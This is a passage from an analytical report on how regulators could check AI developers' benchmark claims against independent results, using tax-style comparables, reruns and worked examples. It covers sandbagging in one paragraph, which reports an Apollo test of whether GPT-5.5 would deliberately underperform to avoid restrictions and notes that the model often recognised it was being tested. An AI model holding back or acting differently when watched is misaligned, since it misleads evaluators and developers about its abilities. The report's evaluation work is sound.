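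METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks, which include some estimated to take people far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are much less likely to soon become too easy for models, but people have to judge the results, and experts can disagree about whether a test is useful, though not about whether a program runs.

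Keeping questions secret slows contamination. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 657 unpublished tasks in one of its office-work tests. However, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to a computer that the developer or another company controls. When METR tests open-source models, it looks for a hosting company that won't keep a record of its private tasks.

### Models and hazards with little data

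Independent data are incomplete even for public models, which are the easiest to test. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it doesn't promise to measure every important model. After an update in May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A regulator looking for four or five rival models released around the same time may find results for only two.

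Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. This is a serious gap because a developer can use a model in its own research before selling it. The developer may also limit what the evaluator can publish, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment.

Developers can also publish measurements that nobody else can repeat. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures on how well 13 models predict text from the company's private code, measured before the training that turns each model into a product. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows such a change. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ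 in how much they gain from writing at length before answering, which improves benchmark results but doesn't affect this prediction error. If so, OpenAI's figures and the independent indexes could both be right.

Independent data are also concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had accelerated, and the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch warned that other fields might not have seen the same acceleration. Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, so the best-measured skills may also be the ones that improve fastest. A regulator who used those skills to predict how well a model does laboratory work could overestimate its ability.

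The biggest gap in the independent data is in biology and chemistry, where developers' claims matter most for safety. Neither the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index nor METR's time horizons cover biological or chemical weapons. Outside groups have written some relevant questions, including the virology test in Anthropic's system card, but an evaluator also needs a version of the model that won't refuse to answer them. The two government institutes are better placed to run such tests, because developers give them access before release and they can handle secret information, but they have good reasons not to publish much of what they find. A safety regulator that wanted to compare one developer's virology score with its rivals' scores would therefore have to get most of the data from the institutes or the rivals.

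## What makes two AI test results comparable

Even when outsiders have tested similar models, a regulator has to decide whether those test results measure what the developer's claim describes. Tax authorities face this question with every firm they consider as a comparable, and most of their procedure applies to AI.

### The tax method applied to a test score

Before comparing test results, a regulator has to work out exactly what the developer has claimed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do at its best, claims that it outperforms another model under equal conditions, and claims that its safeguards withstand attack. If a developer says its model can find flaws in banking software, the test should use the best setup a capable user would put together. If it says the model does this better than its rivals, the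 test should run all the models under equivalent conditions.

The regulator can then compare either scores on the same benchmark or models' positions on a general index. Comparing benchmark scores gives a precise answer but requires a close match between the tests. Comparing index positions tolerates more differences, but general ability is only a rough guide to the score on a particular test.

Rival models of similar date and ability can serve as comparables, and so can the developer's earlier models if outsiders tested them. Tax assessments use a company's own sales to independent customers in a similar way.

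The search has to be narrow because AI models differ far more than distributors' profit margins do. ARC Prize's *Results* has 38 entries dated June to November 2026, 19 of which include a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Under the US tax rule, the interquartile range of those 19 scores would run from 2.55% to 97.46%, so almost any claim would pass. An index like Epoch's gives a much narrower range because it predicts the score of a model with a given capability.

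A tax authority finishes by replacing the company's figure with one from the range, often the median. A regulator shouldn't do this with a test score, because anyone with access to the model can measure the actual score. A claim outside the range is a reason to ask questions and perhaps rerun the test.

### Eight comparability factors

Two test results are fully comparable only if they match on eight factors. Computing budget and number of tries are parts of the test setup, but they have their own rows because evaluators correct for them differently.

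| Factor | What should match | What an evaluator can do if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release | Treat the versions as different models |
| Prompts, tools and software | Everything the model can use or remember | Run both models on the same setup |
| Computing budget | Reasoning effort, and the text or money allowed per task | Compare results at several budgets |
| Number of tries | Attempts per task, and which one counts | Recalculate from task-by-task results |
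| Safeguards | On or off | Count refusals separately |
| Question subset | The same questions | Compare only the questions both models took |
| Scoring | The same grader and rules | Regrade the recorded answers |
| Date | Time since the questions became public | Use new questions |

Researchers have focused most on the effects of prompts, tools and the software known as a harness or scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, the programming benchmark. The median spread between best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points for the same model with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points for the same scaffold with different models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a swing of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of the benchmark, and notes that researchers often present gains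 of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress.

Results can also change when the names of the model and scaffold stay the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found five such cases, with a median spread of 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three entries that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. The scaffold had probably changed between entries.

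Some of the variation in results is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks. Changing the scaffold altered a model's result by up to four tasks. But when the experimenters repeated one run with identical settings, the model solved 13 tasks instead of 11, so a test this small can't measure a scaffold's effect precisely.

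A model may show abilities with a larger computing budget that it doesn't show with a smaller one. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Budgets also affect rankings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting but only ties for first place one setting lower.

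Adjusting a score for the number of tries requires results for each task. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks on one try. If it has a 30% chance on every task, it will solve about 97% of them at least once in ten tries. If it always solves the same 30% and always fails the rest, ten tries will still give 30%. Real models fall between these two cases.

Refusals create a similar uncertainty. If a model with its safeguards on refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the others right, it scores 48%. Without refusals, it might have scored anything from 48% to 68%. An evaluator could assume it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which gives 60%, but those may well be harder.

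Scoring rules can change a result after the test is over. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped giving credit for tasks on which the model had exploited a shortcut. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks as wrong if the model did not produce a full output. An evaluator who left those tasks out would report a higher score from the same run.

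### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a single factor can matter. In each game, the model receives a grid of coloured squares and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize tests models on two setups. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, achieved a best score of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer models.

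| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2. This is presumably an adapter score, because it is far above the model's standard score. Fable 5.2 ranks first of the four models on the standard setup but third with the adapter.

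No single correction would fit all four. Suppose a regulator knew both of Fable's scores but only Gemini's adapter score, and wanted to predict Gemini's score on the standard setup. Subtracting percentage points works badly near 100%, so the regulator could treat each score as a chance of success and convert it to odds. Fable's odds fall from about 43 to 1 with the adapter to 4.3 to 1 without it, a factor of ten. Gemini's odds with the adapter are 39 to 1, and dividing them by ten predicts a score of about 80% on the standard setup, but Gemini scored 49.8%.

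The effect of one factor can also depend on another. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%, respectively. An adjustment for reasoning effort based on one setup would therefore be badly wrong for the other. Higher effort can also cost less. On the standard setup, the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 and the low-effort run about $38,000.

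Developers and evaluators disagree about which setup is fair. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. Changing both raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

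Both sides have a point. The adapter score is a better guide to what customers will get if they use the developer's own software, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same minimal conditions. Even a shared setup may suit some models more than others, though.

One model's adapter score is not comparable with another's standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with its adapter score of 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's official standard score in July was 7.8%. Comparing these two scores suggests a gain of 92 points in eight weeks, but the gain between the models' standard scores is 55 points, which is still remarkable.

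The choice of questions also matters here. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a set that ARC Prize does not publish. OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games, so the two settings raised the score almost threefold. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make the increase look almost fivefold.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% with the official setup to 95.35% with their own. Their setup makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They also reran any game with a score below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, which may account for part of the increase.

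### A worked check

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 62% on a test, and outsiders have measured the model's capability with other tests. On an invented scale, the reference data put its capability, C, at 2.0, with a range of 1.7 to 2.3. The test has a difficulty, D, of 2.5 and a slope, a, of 1.5. The logistic formula from Epoch's index gives the expected score:

1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (2.0 − 2.5))) = 32%.

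The same calculation gives 23% for a capability of 1.7 and 43% for 2.3. The developer's 62% is well above that range and corresponds to a capability of about 2.8.

The range of 23% to 43% reflects only the uncertainty about C, but models' scores also scatter around the curve. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 9 points and the uncertainty about C has a standard deviation of 6. The combined standard deviation is about 11 points, so the claim is roughly 2.7 standard deviations above the expected score. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest claim would be that high about once in 300 cases.

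Now suppose the developer used its own setup, while the outsiders used a standard one. An evaluator runs several rival models both ways and finds that the developer's kind of setup raises their average score on this test from 30% to 45%. This is equivalent to adding 0.43 to C in the formula, which raises the expected score for the developer's model to 47%, with a range of 37% to 59%. The regulator no longer has a discrepancy to pursue, because the claim is only just outside the range before allowing for scatter or for differences in how much each model gains from the setup.

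### Finding the cause of a gap

If the regulator can't make that adjustment, the 30-point gap has at least four possible explanations. The developer's setup may be better, the model may have seen the questions in training, the model may really be that good at this kind of task, or the report may be false. An evaluator with access to the model can distinguish between these explanations by running the test three ways, each time with the developer's budget and number of tries.

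| Explanation | Developer's setup, same questions | Standard setup, same questions | Developer's setup, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better setup | 62% | 32% | 62% |
| Contamination | 62% | 62% | 32% |
| Real advance | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| False report | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Real results will be harder to interpret, since a better setup and some contamination could each explain part of the gap. If the developer published the best of many runs, a rerun will probably score somewhat below 62%. A score of 32% on every run doesn't prove dishonesty, because the developer may have made a mistake, or the evaluator may have the wrong version of the model or have set up the software incorrectly.

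With 100 questions in each run, the evaluator could easily distinguish a score of 62% from one of 32%. Detecting a smaller effect, such as an 8-point drop on new questions, at two standard errors would require about 300 questions in each set.

The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, or lower scores on a harder set will look like evidence of contamination. Human testers can help compare difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. But questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI, so it is useful to give both sets to older models that finished training before the original questions appeared. If those models do equally well on both sets and the new model does much worse on the new one, contamination is the likely reason.

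### Does the analogy with tax hold?

The argument for using comparables on AI assumes that independent results exist for similar models, that evaluators can adjust for the remaining differences, that the comparables are free of the bias the regulator is looking for, and that the model is not unique. If all four assumptions hold, a claim far outside the comparables' range needs an explanation.

Independent results exist for some capabilities but not others. Even ARC Prize's table, which covers well-known public models, has no ARC-AGI-3 score for half of its entries. A regulator can fill gaps like these by paying for more tests, whereas a tax authority can't create independent firms in an industry that has none. But paying for tests won't give the regulator access to a rival's unreleased model.

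Adjusting for differences between tests is the weakest part of the argument. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that how much the scaffold matters depends on the benchmark, and that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that scaffolds' effects on safety tests also vary by benchmark.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* offers some support for simple adjustments. Its model, in which each scaffold adds or subtracts a fixed number of points whichever AI model it runs, explained 98.9% of the variation in SWE-bench scores. But the fit used 20 results to estimate 16 numbers, so even random scores would give about 79% on average. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show more clearly that simple adjustments can fail, because the correction that fitted Fable was 30 points out for Gemini. It is usually safer to rerun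 the comparison models on the developer's setup than to estimate what they would have scored.

Results used to check a claim can also share its bias. If every developer trains on the same leaked questions, all their scores will be too high and an inflated claim will look normal. Outside testing doesn't fix this unless the questions are new. The independent bottlers in the Coca-Cola case, by contrast, had no similar reason to distort their profits in Coca-Cola's favour.

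Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whoever runs it. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test of its alignment in 52% of these cases and in none of the control cases. The result is reassuring for this model, but a model that did hold back could mislead outsiders and its developer in the same way.

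The last premise, that the model is not unique, is false when a developer makes a real breakthrough. A regulator who had only comparable results from July would have doubted GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in September, even though it was correct. Medtronic and Coca-Cola similarly objected when tax authorities compared them with ordinary firms.

However, AI models rarely stay unique for as long as famous brands do. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October. A regulator unsure about the first result could have reassessed it six weeks later, although that would be too late to decide whether GPT-6 was safe to release. Until rivals catch up, an unusually high score is a good reason to retest a model, but not enough to accuse its developer of wrongdoing.

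### Running the test again

Comparables should carry less weight in AI than they do in tax, because an AI evaluator with access to the model can repeat the actual test. A careful repetition is much better evidence about a reported score than any number of comparables. A tax authority can't observe what an independent company would have paid for ranitidine in Glaxo Canada's position in the early 1990s.

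Cost is a smaller obstacle for a regulator than for a research group. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on both setups, and its listed costs for those 12 runs total about $359,000. A regulator could afford that for an important claim but not for every score in every system card.

Comparing claims with results from similar models can help a regulator choose which ones to retest. Suppose developers make 100 claims, of which 10 are badly overstated, and the regulator can run 15 retests. If it picks claims at random, it will find an average of 1.5 overstated ones. If a comparison with similar models flags 7 of the 10 overstated claims and 8 of the 90 accurate ones, the regulator can retest all 15 and find 7 overstatements. It should still retest a few claims at random, because developers could learn to keep their exaggerations within the normal range.

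Results from similar models can also help check the evaluator's work. If a retest gives a score far below both the developer's claim and those results, the evaluator may have used a poor setup. When a developer refuses access to a model, results from similar models may be the only outside evidence about what that model can do.

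## Claims of high capability, checked by outsiders

When a developer advertises a high score for a model, outsiders who test the model often get a lower one. In the best-documented cases, the developer had usually tested a different version of the model, used more computing power or picked favorable benchmarks.

### The tested model and the released one

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and gave its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems but that o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own result for the released model, about 10%.

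Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the scores may differ because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI ran 180 problems and Epoch ran 290. The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap if nearly all of OpenAI's 180 were among Epoch's 290. A 10% score on Epoch's set is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were in OpenAI's set, the score on that set would be only 16%. Epoch's setup may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on the text a model could process per problem tenfold because models were reaching it more often.

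The released o3 also differed from the December version. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou replied that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* supports this, reporting that the released model did significantly worse than the December version on ARC Prize's puzzles.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out that OpenAI's December announcement contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and that Epoch's later result agreed with the lower one. OpenAI therefore did not report a false number. Of the four kinds of misstatement, this is closest to a favourable choice of method. Chen disclosed the choice, but few viewers could have known how much "aggressive" settings added. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. It scored 32% with a programming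 tool, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, but only 11% in Epoch's test. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance out of the model.

FrontierMath was also less independent than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch holds back. Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI's funding a month after the o3 announcement. A company that has the answers could train on them, but a later result suggests that this did not inflate OpenAI's scores much. On the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 and five of the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Contamination should have made it do better on the problems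 OpenAI could see, although eight solved problems are weak evidence.

The benchmark also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The errors had made every model's score too low, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the rankings hardly changed.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was a clearer case of advertising one model with another's score. Meta's announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, promoted a model called Maverick by citing a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. When the leaderboard added the model that people could download, it ranked 32nd, behind several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

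Chatbot Arena's voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. The Decoder reported that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth under the leaderboard's alternative ranking, which corrects for length and formatting. Presentation therefore probably explains only part of the gap between the two versions.

Meta replied that it tries out many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and tightened its policy.

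The word "experimental" made Meta's sentence literally true, but a reader would naturally have taken the score as evidence about the model on offer. Meta denied inflating its scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. "Fudged" could mean swapping the versions or something worse, so it doesn't settle whether any of Meta's numbers were false.

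### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena shortly before the launch, and another 16 on its leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Releasing only the best of several private versions is selective reporting, but Chatbot Arena's operators allowed it. The researchers and the operators disagree about how much it inflates scores.

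On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the researchers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap could therefore easily be luck, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained a few places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

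The paper's simulation of testing larger numbers of versions is less convincing. Its summary says that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, while its main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply defending the leaderboard, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for that curve.

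Arena (formerly LMArena) estimates that testing 50 versions of a model with 3,000 votes each, then choosing the highest scorer, inflates the score by about 11 points through luck. This is plausible, because the standard error after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 14 points too high. Arena adds that the error shrinks towards zero as people continue to vote on the released model.

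Arena also says that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer may test several versions, and that Cohere had tested two to three times as many versions as OpenAI or xAI since January 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help a developer find a version that really is better. Arena seems right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once the model has thousands of votes. But new votes correct the score only if the developer releases the version that won, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

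The version of a model that voters like best may not be the best at other work. When researchers trained a model partly on Chatbot Arena data, its success rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits elsewhere were limited. Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

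### Choosing the benchmarks

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
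|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Programming | 44% | 60% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |

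V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but scored well below it on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of these, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use non-public questions. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 look better, but nothing in CAISI's results suggests that DeepSeek made up a score.

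CAISI's eight-month estimate also depends on its choices. It weighted the five fields equally, so the single set of puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by about 5 points in a plain average of the nine scores, and by about 8 points if the scores are first averaged within each field. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard, but the chart it set beside DeepSeek's figures includes only benchmarks on which V4 lagged.

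CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, supported half of the developer's claim. Z.ai released the model in June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models process similar amounts of text. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the strongest model with downloadable weights. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

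PortBench tests models on rewriting a program in another programming language, while Z.ai's claim was about standard benchmarks, so the two don't directly contradict each other. GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public questions in training, or Z.ai may have concentrated on the skills those benchmarks measure. The model could also be bad at translating programs. Testing it on new questions with Z.ai's setup would help distinguish between these explanations.

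CAISI is not neutral. It belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI, and it publishes political findings as well as technical ones. For example, CAISI (2025) scored models on how often their answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench without CAISI's help, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private.

Some of its choices are evidence against a simple bias, though. It ran both models with the developers' recommended settings, and it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on another mathematics test and on GPQA-Diamond. It reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its results on the public benchmarks are therefore fairly credible, since anyone can repeat them, but its estimate of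 the overall lag in months deserves more caution.

CAISI has also tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

### Figures that changed after publication

The Internet Archive saved several copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which gave outsiders an unusual way to check a developer. Forlini compared the copies and found that a number of scores had changed within hours.

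| Score | First version | Later that day | By 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so the changes briefly made its lead over Anthropic's model look twice as large. Other changes favored Anthropic, with two of its models gaining almost 2 points each on a health benchmark.

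OpenAI said that most test scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. The FrontierMath changes involve only a few problems. The hardest tier has 41 private problems, and the three scores for Fable 5.1 correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size between two runs. Still, OpenAI should have rechecked the 78% score, because Epoch AI had measured the previous version, Fable 5, at 88% in June.

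OpenAI reversed several changes, including some that favoured it, which suggests honest error or haste. Outsiders cannot settle the question for the hallucination rate, because it comes from an internal test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of questions in the test. ARC Prize did confirm the announcement's most prominent claim, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a more powerful setup than the benchmark's standard one.

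### Comparisons across many models

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so comparisons that include ordinary results are useful. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each developer.

| Model | Reported | Epoch's result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
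| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The average gap is 0.7 points, and none of the eight differences is statistically significant, not even Maverick's. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, but the test could detect only large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

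Mistral's figure also came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Without that figure, six of the seven remaining gaps are positive and the average gap is 1.1 points. This could be due to chance or to a slight tendency for developers to publish their better runs.

A broader comparison found a larger gap. Donahue's *About This Project* describes an attempt, through SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship, to match developers' scores with outsiders' scores for the same models. SPAR reports that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese companies. Some large gaps pulled the average up.

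The 5.0 figure should be treated with caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that the data cover 15 benchmarks as of March 2026 and that AI models were used to match the names of models and tests. The lowest of its three quality grades is for pairs with openly different test methods. Part of the gap may reflect elicitation, since an outsider's standard setup will often give a lower score than a developer's carefully tuned one. The same page also describes an example gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average, which is inconsistent with 5.0.

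In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, they could compare different organisations' results on the same measure, and 94 of these (52%) differed by more than their 5% threshold. The share was only 7.2% when they counted every combination with more than one reporting party. The analysis doesn't give the direction of the differences, and its threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

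### How often claims fail, and why

These comparisons suggest that developers' scores are most reliable on simple public quizzes. A better setup can't raise a model's score much on GPQA-Diamond. When Epoch AI ran one OpenAI model on it with various prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores on SWE-bench Verified depend much more on the scaffold. Developers are also likely to be careful with a test that any competitor can quickly repeat.

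A developer can report a flattering score without intending to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many reasonable prompts. Most of the developers' reported scores were above the median across those prompts. As the paper points out, a team may publish the result of whichever prompt worked best during development. If every team does this, the scores may all be a little too high while the rankings remain roughly right.

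Even a developer that measures its own model accurately can overstate its lead if its rivals' scores come from a different test setup. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, the developers copied at least some of their competitors' scores from other reports, where the setup may have been different. Developers reran the competing models under one setup in only eight of the 40.

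This evidence doesn't give a reliable rate of false or misleading claims. Even if the eight models were a random sample, finding no large discrepancy among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The sample wasn't random, because Epoch chose each developer's best model among those it had already tested. Reporters are also more likely to write about a score that fails an independent check than one that passes, so claims seem to fail more often than they do if judged by the famous cases.

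The choice of which claims to check also hides failures. Only eight of the 40 technical reports included any third-party test. Outsiders mostly check public benchmarks and released models, where developers have the most reason to be accurate. Reuel and colleagues found that scores reported only by developers were especially common for agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Scores on those tests depend heavily on the setup, so inflated claims are probably most likely to go unnoticed there.

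## Claims that risk is low

Outsiders can check for an inflated benchmark score by rerunning the test, and a much lower result is a good reason to question the developer's score. Rerunning a test helps less when the developer says its model is bad at something dangerous. If outsiders also get a low score, the model may really be weak, or both they and the developer may have failed to bring out its full ability.

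### What a low score can show

A test sets only a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails to break into a simulated network might succeed with better tools, more tries or a different prompt. Outside testers can therefore refute a claim that a model is weak but can't fully confirm it. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If an evaluator gets 45% from the same model, the developer's figure was too low. A result of 18% would be consistent with the developer's figure, but a criminal with more time might still get 45%.

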